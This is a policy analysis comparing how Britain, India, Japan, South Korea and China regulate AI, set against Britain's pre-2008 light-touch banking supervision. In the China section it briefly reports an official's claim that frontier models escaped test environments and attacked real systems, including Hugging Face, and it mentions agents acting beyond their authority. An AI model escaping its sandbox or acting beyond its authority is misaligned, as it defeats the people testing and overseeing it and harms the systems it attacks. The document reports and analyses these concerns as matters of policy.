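Britain has tried light-touch regulation in a high-risk industry before. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and markets under a single statute. Gordon Brown, then finance minister, told business leaders in 2005 that he wanted regulation in general to have "not just a light touch but a limited touch", with every inspection and form justified. In 2006 he praised the "light touch system" in the City of London and contrasted it with the stricter accounting law that the United States had passed after its corporate scandals. Ministers used the phrase partly to attract foreign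 banks.

The FSA preferred to call its approach "risk-based" and "principles-based". Risk-based meant that supervisors spent most of their time where a failure would do most damage. Principles-based meant that the FSA set broad standards, such as a duty to manage risks responsibly, instead of detailed instructions. The approach was sensible in principle, but in practice the FSA completed a full assessment of the mortgage lender Northern Rock in early 2006 and scheduled the next one for up to three years later. Northern Rock ran out of funding in September 2007, and its customers queued to withdraw their savings.

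After the wider collapse of 2008, the government asked the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, to review what had gone wrong. The Turner Review, published in March 2009, found that the regulator had wrongly assumed that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's senior managers were better placed than officials to judge its risks. Supervisors had therefore checked that a bank had the right committees and procedures, but seldom challenged its business model. They had also looked at banks one by one and missed the risks that built up across the system. Turner recommended more capital, limits on borrowing, rules on liquidity (ready access to cash) and much more intrusive supervision. The same month, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles".

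Some of this applies closely to AI. The main argument for letting developers write their own safety frameworks is also that managers know best, and an auditor who only checks that a framework is in place would repeat the FSA's mistake. AI regulators could also neglect the whole system, as the FSA did. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same three or four models, each regulator may be satisfied with its own sector while a single fault threatens all of them. Regulators have also faced similar political pressure. In 2005 Tony Blair complained publicly that respectable companies saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting", and in January 2025 Starmer's government replaced the head of the competition regulator after finding its plans for promoting growth too weak.

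In other respects the two cases differ a great deal.

| | Banks under the FSA in 2007 | Frontier developers in Britain in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | required | not required |
| Giving information to the supervisor or testing body | compulsory | by agreement |
| Principles | binding, with fines for breaches | not binding |
| Ways to measure risk | established, though supervisors relied on them too much | still under development |
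| Home of the main companies | Britain, for several of the largest banks | mostly the United States |

In the first three rows of the table, Britain's approach to frontier AI is lighter than the FSA's light-touch financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. The FSA already had strong powers but used them timidly, so it could tighten its supervision within months of the crisis. AISI would need an act of Parliament to do the same.

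The last two rows of the table support the government's approach. Supervisors in 2007 could have required banks to hold more capital, a well-understood remedy that would have made British banks safer whatever other countries did. Nobody has devised an equivalent requirement for AI. The banking crisis is also imperfect evidence against light-touch regulation, because banks also failed in the United States, where examiners worked inside the largest ones, and because international capital rules were too weak everywhere.

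Britain's experience with banks is relevant to the fear that regulation will drive AI companies away. Britain taxed banks' balance sheets and required the largest banks to separate high-street banking from trading. HSBC considered moving abroad for months but decided in 2016 to stay. However, London was one of the world's two leading financial centres, and Britain gives AI developers no comparable reason to stay.

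### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. He wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, built on four guardrails that 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

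- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI will draft technical standards for the talks, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He asked companies to be transparent but did not announce a bill requiring it. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres and providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham had just disclosed that attackers using AI tools had disrupted the ministry that pays pensions and benefits. If an AI agent broke into a water company's systems, the company would have to report the attack, but British law would not require the agent's developer to report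 that it had lost control of the agent.

Britain has a good reason to seek principles abroad first. If all the G20 countries adopted the same rules, no developer could escape them by leaving Britain, and the rules would reach the companies that matter most. But the second and third guardrails are already law elsewhere. California and the EU require incident reports, and Illinois requires independent audits. Britain could adopt similar duties now without being the first to do so, and would then have a better case for asking other countries to follow.

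Timing is also a problem. The leaders' summit is on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is a year after the announcement. Donelan thought a bill would take the same amount of time when she argued in 2023 that an international agreement would be quicker. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit. The compact also needs American support, but Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

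Burnham's precedent is the response to the financial crisis. He told the United Nations in September that the G20 had formed small working groups in 2008 to agree on principles that each country then put into effect, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). The method produced stricter standards for bank capital, but governments agreed to them after their own banks had failed, and the standards bound banks only once each country had written them into its own rules.

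## India's governance guidelines and the AI laws of Japan and South Korea

India, Japan and South Korea all want to attract AI companies, and all three have chosen lighter rules than the European Union's. The titles of their texts are a poor guide to what each requires. Developers face no penalties under India's "guidelines" or Japan's "act". South Korea's "basic act" sounds the vaguest of the three, but it contains the most specific duties and imposes small fines.

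### India's broad use of "governance"

India's initial position was close to Britain's. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The committee proposed to govern the uses of AI through existing sector regulators and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". It saw no need for a separate law "given the current assessment of risks". It expected wide adoption of AI to bring growth and jobs, and didn't want to burden a young industry.

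The committee also thought that existing laws could deal with many of the harms. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can face charges under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code. A 2023 data protection law restricts training on personal data without consent. It was not yet in force when the committee wrote, and its main duties don't start until May 2027.

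The committee acknowledged gaps in existing law, which may take time to fix. The Information Technology Act shields "intermediaries", a category so broad that it includes cyber cafés, from liability for what other people post. The committee doubted that this immunity covers a model that writes its own text, and wanted parliament to clarify this. It also wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because software that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It left copyright to another committee, which promised its second paper by February 2026. *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the paper had still not appeared by October.

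For everything else, the committee recommended voluntary measures. Companies would publish transparency reports, handle complaints and report incidents to a national database without fear of penalties. In return they might get official certificates or permission to test products under relaxed rules. The committee offered this soft law as a first stage and expected regulators to make some of the measures compulsory as the industry matured.

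The committee wrote that "effective governance includes not just regulation, but other forms of policy engagement", and gave education, infrastructure and diplomacy as examples. Only one of its six groups of recommendations has "regulation" in its title. The first group is about infrastructure and includes subsidised access to AI chips, which the committee therefore treats as part of AI governance.

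This is the umbrella sense of "governance", and the definition clearly doesn't promise legislation. But it lets the government report progress on governance without restraining anyone. Mint's *AI governance* (2026), a review of the first year, lists more than 45,000 shared chips and 543 approved training labs alongside new rules on deepfakes.

The government also made the guidelines sound stricter than they are. In December 2025 its publicity office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), said that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But only the sector regulators can forbid a deployment, and only where an existing law gives them the power.

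The committee also proposed three bodies: a group to coordinate policy across government, a panel of experts to advise it, and an AI Safety Institute to test systems and draft standards. None would have its own power to punish companies. In April 2026 the government set up the coordinating group, now named the AI Governance and Economic Group. The committee had suggested the government's chief scientific adviser as chair, but the job went to Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT. Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan* describes the group's added economic tasks, which include forecasting job losses and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The expert panel includes representatives of three industry associations, according to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*.

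### India's turn towards a law

India made some binding rules within months of the guidelines. In February 2026 MeitY amended its rules under the Information Technology Act to require labels on AI-generated content and to shorten the deadline for removing illegal deepfakes to three hours after an official order. Platforms that don't comply can lose their legal immunity. In June the central bank drafted guidelines on how lenders should manage the risks of their models. None of these measures covers how a frontier developer tests or secures a model.

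Ministers then dropped the position that India needed no AI law. MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, had said in December 2025 that the government was not planning one, but by July he thought one might be necessary (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On October 8 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Two weeks later he explained that the risks had "crossed a threshold" (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*). He wanted AI to stay under human control, with some way to stop systems that people could no longer control, but didn't say who would be able to stop them.

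The committee had tied its advice to the risks in 2025, and those risks changed, so India's change of plan doesn't prove that the guidelines failed. When the World Bank recommended in October that developing countries rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws, Krishnan replied that this resembled India's earlier plan but that "the times have again changed", according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*.

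The consultation paper had still not appeared in early December. An official told Hindustan Times (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*) that whenever the ministry finished it, something new happened and the text needed updating. This is a clear example of the pacing problem, but it is a poor reason for delay, since a consultation paper only has to ask questions. The official expected the law to set broad principles and leave detailed rules to sector regulators. According to unnamed sources in NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*, the government is considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models and may introduce a bill in the next budget session. If it does, India will have moved from "governance" to regulation in about fifteen months.

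### Japan and agile governance

Japan's law grew out of an idea called agile governance. In a series of reports that began in 2020, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry argued that detailed rules can't keep up with systems that change after release. It wanted the law to set goals, such as safety, and let companies decide how to meet them. A company would analyse its risks, set targets, build controls, run them, evaluate the results and adjust. It would also revisit the targets when the technology or public expectations changed. Regulators would review and revise their own rules in the same way. The name comes from agile software development, in which programmers release small changes and revise them often.

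The ministry's reports also proposed penalties in proportion to the harm a company causes, with leniency for companies that investigate and disclose their own failures. This would give companies a financial reason to keep looking for problems.

Japan has so far adopted the flexibility without the penalties. In 2024 the government published voluntary guidelines that recommended the cycle to companies that build or use AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the government signalled a preference for strong AI regulation early that year, and a working group of the governing party sketched a bill with duties and penalties for developers of the largest models. But the law that parliament passed in May 2025 has no penalties and no special duties for those developers.

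Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) is meant to promote AI research and use, as its full title indicates. Under Article 7, any business that develops AI products or uses AI in its work "must cooperate" with government measures and should try to use AI actively to become more efficient. Under Article 8, citizens should take more interest in AI. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, a government summary, describes the aim as making Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI.

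The Act is more specific about what the government must do. It creates a headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, to draft a national AI plan. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. Article 16 comes closest to giving it a supervisory role, because officials must analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and, based on what they find, give companies guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures", which the Act doesn't define. A company that refused to answer an official's questions would arguably break its duty to cooperate, but the Act sets out no consequence for doing so.

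Japan's cabinet approved its first AI plan in December 2025, but the government had already begun asking companies to change their behaviour. When OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced clips of well-known anime characters in October 2025, the government asked the company not to infringe copyright, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, mentioned the new Act as a possible next step. In January 2026 officials asked Elon Musk's company X to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people. Both companies tightened their controls, but rights holders or other governments were also pressing them to act, so the effect of the Act is impossible to isolate.

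Japanese officials have long steered companies through informal requests, known as administrative guidance. Companies usually comply because they expect to need the same ministry's goodwill later. But since the 1990s Japanese law has forbidden officials to punish a company for declining such a request. The method also depends on a long relationship, which a foreign developer may not have. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that lawmakers expect the Act to cover foreign companies, but an advisory law is hard to enforce even in Japan, and harder abroad.

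### South Korea's binding duties

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. The Korean word for a law of this type literally means "basic law". CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "framework act" instead. Either name suggests a statement of principles, and a good part of the Act does promote the industry, with support for data centres, training data and small companies. It also imposes binding duties on three kinds of AI:

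- Generative AI. Companies must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces.
- High-impact AI, meaning systems in areas such as healthcare, energy and the assessment of pupils. Companies must manage the risks, be able to explain results and keep a person in charge.
- High-performance AI. Developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and be able to respond to safety incidents.

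The last group is the one that concerns frontier developers. A government decree sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, but adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how much harm it could do. When the law took effect, the science ministry said that no model anywhere yet met all of these criteria. It also knew of almost no high-impact systems in the country apart from self-driving vehicles. At first, then, only the labelling duty affected many companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* says that the providers of most AI systems "are not regulated".

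The largest fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or about $21,000, which is small compared with the EU's turnover-based fines and about a fiftieth of California's maximum. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative where a foreign company must have one, and disobeying an order from the science minister to stop or correct a violation. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore first get an order, and would be fined only if it disobeyed that order.

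The size of the fine matters most for large companies. One test for whether a foreign company needs a local representative is whether its annual revenue exceeds roughly $681 million, as converted by the law firm Cooley (2026). The maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of that revenue. If a proper risk assessment cost such a company $200,000 a year, it would save $179,000 by skipping the assessment and paying the fine. A company that pays for the assessment anyway must have some other motive, such as its reputation or its relations with the government.

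The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect, and to investigate in the meantime only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. Fines are therefore unlikely before late January 2027.

### The first year in South Korea

Companies had little time to prepare. An official agency published practical guidance on high-impact and generative AI on the day the law took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The news agency AJP reported that the industry was scrambling to understand its obligations. In a survey by Startup Alliance, an industry group, only about 2 per cent of AI start-ups had a full compliance plan a month before the law took effect.

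Critics attacked the law from both sides. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) records that when the government published a draft of the decree in November 2025, the Korean press summed up the complaints as "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness". Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, objected that the law mostly protects the "users" of AI, who are often hospitals and banks, and does much less for the patients and borrowers the systems are used to assess. Both complaints can be true, because a start-up may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether its product is high-impact even if the law does little for the people the product affects.

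The first amendments, which took effect in July 2026, direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and add support for people who have difficulty using AI. Companies were still complaining that the criteria for high-impact AI were unclear, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

Lawmakers wanted many more changes. The Korean journalist 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills in the six weeks to early August. Some would make the Act stricter. One would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety, and another would make companies limit in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do. Others would loosen it, for example by exempting minor edits like colour correction from labelling. All nine were still at an early stage in August.

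| | India's Guidelines | Japan's AI Promotion Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | a committee that the ministry appointed | parliament, which leaves guidelines to the government | parliament, with thresholds set by decree |
| Are they binding? | no | companies must cooperate, but the Act gives no details | yes |
| Who checks? | sector regulators, under other laws | the government may study cases of harm | the science minister, who can investigate |
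| What follows a breach? | nothing, unless it also breaks another law | advice or guidance | an order, then up to 30 million won; some breaches can bring a fine directly; none in the first year |

### Whether a mild law is better than none

Supporters of mild framework laws argue that such laws give investors certainty. A company deciding where to build a data centre or launch a product can plan around a known law, even an imperfect one, while a country without a law may pass a harsh one after the next scandal. Recent Indian policy illustrates the worry, since a company that believed Krishnan in December 2025 would have expected no AI law, but within ten months his minister was promising one.

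But six months after South Korea's law took effect, companies still didn't know which systems counted as high-impact, and parliament was considering nine sets of changes. A company that is unsure can ask the science minister to confirm whether its system qualifies. Japan's law is stable mainly because it requires so little, and investors can't tell from it what Japan will require if a serious accident happens.

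There is hardly any direct evidence on how these policies affect investment. In December 2025, a month after India's government said it needed no AI law, Microsoft and Amazon each announced plans to invest more than $15 billion in the country. Large investors evidently don't insist on a statute. But these companies also care about electricity, land, taxes and customers, and they had probably made most of their plans before the guidelines came out. Nobody has yet compared investment before and after the Japanese and Korean laws in a way that separates their effect from the worldwide boom in AI spending, and a year or so of data would be too little to do so.

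The other argument is that a mild law makes stricter rules easier to introduce later. Officials gain a legal mandate, staff and experience, and lawmakers can amend an existing act instead of starting from nothing. There is some support for this in South Korea, where the government can change the compute threshold by decree and the bill on dangerous models would add a chapter to a system that already has a responsible minister and a safety institute. Lawmakers who want weaker rules can amend the existing act too, as the labelling bills show.

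An older Japanese law is a better test because enough time has passed to see its effects. In 1985 Japan passed an equal opportunity law that required employers only to "endeavour" to treat women equally in hiring and promotion, with no penalty for failing. Many large companies complied on paper by creating a career track, filled mostly with men, and a clerical track, filled mostly with women. In 1997 parliament replaced the duty to endeavour with a ban on discrimination, which took effect in 1999. The mild law did lead to a stricter one, but it took fourteen years, which is too long to wait when frontier AI changes so fast.

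A government can make binding rules on AI without passing a statute about AI. Three months after its guidelines appeared, India made binding rules on deepfakes under a law from 2000, which it could use because that law already covered online platforms. India has no comparable law on the testing of frontier models, so a framework act would be more useful in that area.

Opponents reply that a law without real sanctions doesn't protect the public, but lets the government say it has regulated AI and companies say they comply, so the public may stop asking for more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* counts Japan as the second major economy in its region to enact "comprehensive AI legislation", after South Korea. From that description alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that the two countries had done much the same thing.

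*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 assessment of 24 countries, gives the reply some indirect support. It found that most were fairly well prepared in institutions but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Governments evidently find it easier to set up institutions than to check on companies. But the assessment relies on public documents and doesn't compare countries with mild laws to countries with none, so it can't show that mild laws cause complacency.

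Events in 2026 are also some evidence against the fear of complacency, since Indian ministers moved towards a law and Korean lawmakers proposed stricter duties within months of the first ones. In both countries the pressure came largely from more capable models and cyberattacks, which a mild law neither caused nor prevented. The claim that such laws protect people is even harder to judge. South Korea's fines haven't started and Japan's law has none, so neither country has yet seen what happens when a developer refuses to comply.

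## China's binding rules and its word for governance

Japan and South Korea have general AI laws with light duties. China has no general AI law, but a company can't legally offer the public a chatbot there until it has passed tests set by the state. Chinese developers have become the main rivals of American ones, so China is an important case for the argument that regulation makes a country fall behind. Foreign readers often misjudge what China requires, partly because the key Chinese words have no exact English equivalents.

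### Zhili, jianguan and anquan

Translators usually render *zhili* as "governance". The character *zhi* contains the sign for water, and its early uses include taming rivers. It can also mean treating an illness or, as an adjective, well ordered. *Li* meant working jade along its grain before it meant putting things in order. Officials today use *zhili* for cleaning up a polluted lake or a congested road, so the word suggests a disorder and someone with the authority to correct it. The commentary *marketing China-governance*, by the research firm China Policy, adds that the word once had overtones of punishment.

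The Communist Party adopted the word "governance" partly as a defence against the World Bank's "good governance", which favoured open and accountable government. The Party wanted a version that fitted one-party rule. In November 2013 its Central Committee made modernising China's "governance system and governance capacity" a goal of reform, and in the same decision replaced "social management" with "social governance". By 2019 officials were promoting "China-governance" as a slogan at home and abroad. China Policy thinks such rhetorical use tends to leave the word without a clear meaning. Offe suspected the same of "governance" in the West.

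Official Chinese also has a term for good governance, *shanzhi*, which entered high-level Party documents in 2014. According to Drinhausen's *Good Governance*, it covers efficient public services, less corruption and government through law. The United Nations and the European Union also include civic participation, the protection of minorities and cooperation with independent groups in their definitions. Scholars close to the Party reject this "catch all" approach, and officials have even praised Hong Kong's National Security Law as a step towards good governance.

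Chinese political scientists know the Western literature on self-organising networks, but in official use *zhili* means governance led by the Party, with companies, trade associations and citizens taking part. It is an umbrella term like Schiff's and does not imply that the state is stepping back.

*Jianguan*, literally "watch and manage", is much closer to regulation in the core sense. It appears in the everyday names of the agencies that supervise banks and markets. In September 2026 Chinese officials published a framework that uses both words. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a *zhili* arrangement that combines government *jianguan* with companies' own responsibility, industry self-discipline, public scrutiny and international cooperation. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who also distinguished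 the two, speaking of the need to "calibrate regulation and governance". So an official who promises better *zhili* hasn't necessarily promised a rule.

*Anquan* is harder to translate, because it means both "safety" and "security". The official English title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses "safety". TC260 is a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The committee's name, on the same title page, also contains *anquan*, but there it is translated as part of "cybersecurity".

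The choice affects what a foreign reader expects. "AI safety" suggests accidents, misuse and loss of control. The framework covers all of these, but also threats to the state's ideology. It counts some countries' export controls as an inherent risk of AI because they can cut off supplies, as the Korean news site OhmyNews points out. A reader who saw only the English title could conclude that the framework was Beijing's promise to deal with runaway AI, without realizing that it also covers foreign chip controls. If the title said "security", the reader might take the text for a national security paper and overlook its advice on loss of control. Britain had to choose between the two ideas when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but a Chinese translator could use *anquan* in both names.

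The same ambiguity affects a pledge that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed in December 2024. The Chinese version uses *anquan* where the English version has "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project, which studies Party language, disagrees. It found that ten of the 17 companies had contributed to a security standard whose list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official creed. The pledge's wording fits both readings, so the binding rules are better evidence of what the companies must do.

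### From a new model to a public chatbot

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has built a chatbot. If only its own staff use it, the main rules don't apply, because the generative AI measures cover services for the public in mainland China. The CAC and six other agencies issued these measures in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15 that year. Before and after opening the chatbot to the public, the start-up has to complete several steps:

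- Test the model. A national standard, in force since November 1, 2025, lists 31 risks and calls for at least 2,000 test questions, with monthly updates. An earlier version from February 2024 set pass marks. In a sample of 1,000 questions, at least 900 answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.
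- Submit a security assessment and file the model. The CAC's provincial office checks the application and passes it to the national office. The start-up also files details of its algorithm under rules from 2022.
- Control the content. The measures ban output that incites subversion or undermines national unity, among other things. If the chatbot produces something illegal, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.
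- Label the output. Since September 1, 2025, providers have had to add a notice that people can see or hear, and a hidden label in the file's data.

The start-up can't launch until the CAC accepts its application, so "filing" is a misleadingly mild word for the process in English. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, a 2026 report in The Straits Times, more accurately calls the system a licensing regime. The national standard is officially only "recommended", but a company that ignores it has little chance of getting through the filing. The system comes closer to approval before release than anything in California's law or the EU's AI Act. Services can get through, though, and 346 had done so by the end of March 2025.

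The content rules affect the answers users get. China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu recommended none and described the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also praised the government. One question to three models is a small test, but the answers are what one would expect if the companies had prepared for the state's questions.

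The measures set no fines, so regulators apply penalties from older cybersecurity and data laws or suspend the service. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes the first publicly disclosed penalties under the measures, in Shanghai in June 2025. Regulators had ordered several companies to take their services offline until they complied. Three resumed service without approval or adequate safeguards, so the regulators ordered them to correct the violations and opened investigations.

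### Severe risks

These steps have little to do with whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Singer contrasts them with California's law, which requires companies to plan for both risks. China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers more of the severe risks but is soft law. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the second edition, from September 2025, warned that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive material on these weapons out of their training data, and recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and human control over final decisions. The preface to the 2026 edition also warns that AI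 has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control.

Law professor Wen Yuheng told state television that the 2026 edition is a guide that regulators can nevertheless use as a ruler to measure companies (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That gives companies a reason to follow it, because they need the CAC's approval for their next model. But unlike the EU's code of practice, China's framework isn't backed by a legal duty to reduce systemic risk, so a developer that ignored its advice on weapons data would probably not break any AI rule.

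Its advice may not stay voluntary for long. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after the first edition, the committee published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards took effect within the next nine months.

China's next binding rules may cover AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes these provisions as rules, though Mondaq classes the text as a policy document. Officials are also drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI expects to be the first in the world. In September a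 senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, urged vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face.

If a Chinese model did the same during a test, the generative AI measures would not apply, because its developer would not yet be offering a service to the public. General hacking law would apply, as in California. Chinese companies may well run their own tests for such dangers. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing with contributors who include staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release and setting limits in advance. But a CAC official admitted in September that routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards still has gaps, according to CCTV News.

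### The postponed AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it dropped the item and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued that this was not a retreat, because other laws had been dropped from the plans and later restored. Zhang thought the government wanted to coordinate a general law with narrower ones on data, algorithms and particular uses. MLex's *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025) instead linked the caution over legislation to the industry's calls for growth and to rivalry with the United States.

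China's case for waiting resembles Britain's and India's, though Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* adds that courts and local trials can show what works before legislators write it into a statute. Unlike those two countries, China made binding rules for chatbots while it waited.

Neither China nor the United States has a comprehensive AI law, but a start-up in Hangzhou must meet more requirements before launch than one in San Francisco. Geopolitechs reports that some American companies have cited China's lack of such a law as a reason not to regulate AI strictly in the United States. These companies mistake the lack of a general AI law for a lack of AI rules.

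In its 2026 plan, published in May, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists no AI law among the 14 drafts due to go to the legislature. The state planning agency repeated the promise in July and again on November 3, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the legislature ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), though it had not yet passed an AI law.

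The rules that did appear were narrower. A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026, with a provision on AI. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes the draft provision as covering support for research and infrastructure, better ethical standards and closer monitoring of risks. Most of this directs the government and gives companies few specific duties.

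In December 2025, the CAC also published draft rules for AI that imitates a human personality, such as companion chatbots, and took comments into January. Providers would have to remind users that they are talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user talks about suicide. A service with a million registered users would need a security assessment. These duties address the danger of emotional dependence, which the 2023 measures barely covered, and are unrelated to frontier capabilities.

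### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents for use in settings such as defence. Core technology from other leading models would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under the licence rule if it met any one of three conditions:

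- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on performance, usage, safety or some other measure.

The first condition is the same as California's threshold, and by October 20 no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models had at least 2 trillion parameters. The third condition is vague, because ranking bodies disagree and a weak model might still be in the top ten on some narrow measure.

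The commerce ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, including published model weights. ChinaTalk notes that companies therefore have a reason to release their largest models quickly, before the rules become final, which would do little to prevent misuse. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, even though the list is still a draft.

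These would be binding rules on frontier models, but they would restrict who abroad can get the technology without requiring developers to make their models safe. The American order against Fable 5 in June also relied on export law. Both governments evidently found it easier to restrict foreigners' access to a model than to write rules for how its developer tests it.

The table sorts China's main measures by their legal force.

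| Measure | Date | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | binding | content, data and users' rights |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | binding | telling people what AI has made |
| Security standard | November 2025 | recommended, but hard to avoid when filing | 31 risks, with political content first |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | binding, but its AI provision mostly directs the state | research, ethics and monitoring |
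| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | policy document | agents that act beyond their authority |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | guidance | a broad list that includes loss of control |
| Export controls | October 2026 | draft, with registration already compulsory | technology leaving the country |

### Whether regulation has held China back

Supporters of deregulation in Washington assume that a country that regulates AI will lose the race. China has had binding rules for chatbots since 2023, and its record since then fits both that assumption and the opposite view. It is still somewhat behind the United States, but its companies have come much closer to the American ones.

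The growth of China's AI industry shows that a country can build a strong one under binding rules. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier, according to Xinhua. In July 2026 the planning agency said that people worldwide had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released open models with about a trillion parameters, as ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports. Downloads can overstate use, since one developer may download the same model many times. But The Straits Times also found that Chinese start-ups had made significant progress in closing the gap that summer.

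It is hard to tell whether China's AI industry would be stronger without binding rules, because the government adjusts them to the state of the economy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides recent Chinese policy into periods. Regulation was minimal from 2017 to early 2020, and the Party then tightened its control over technology companies until late 2022. After that it loosened restrictions to revive growth. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 began a new period, in which the direction of policy was less settled.

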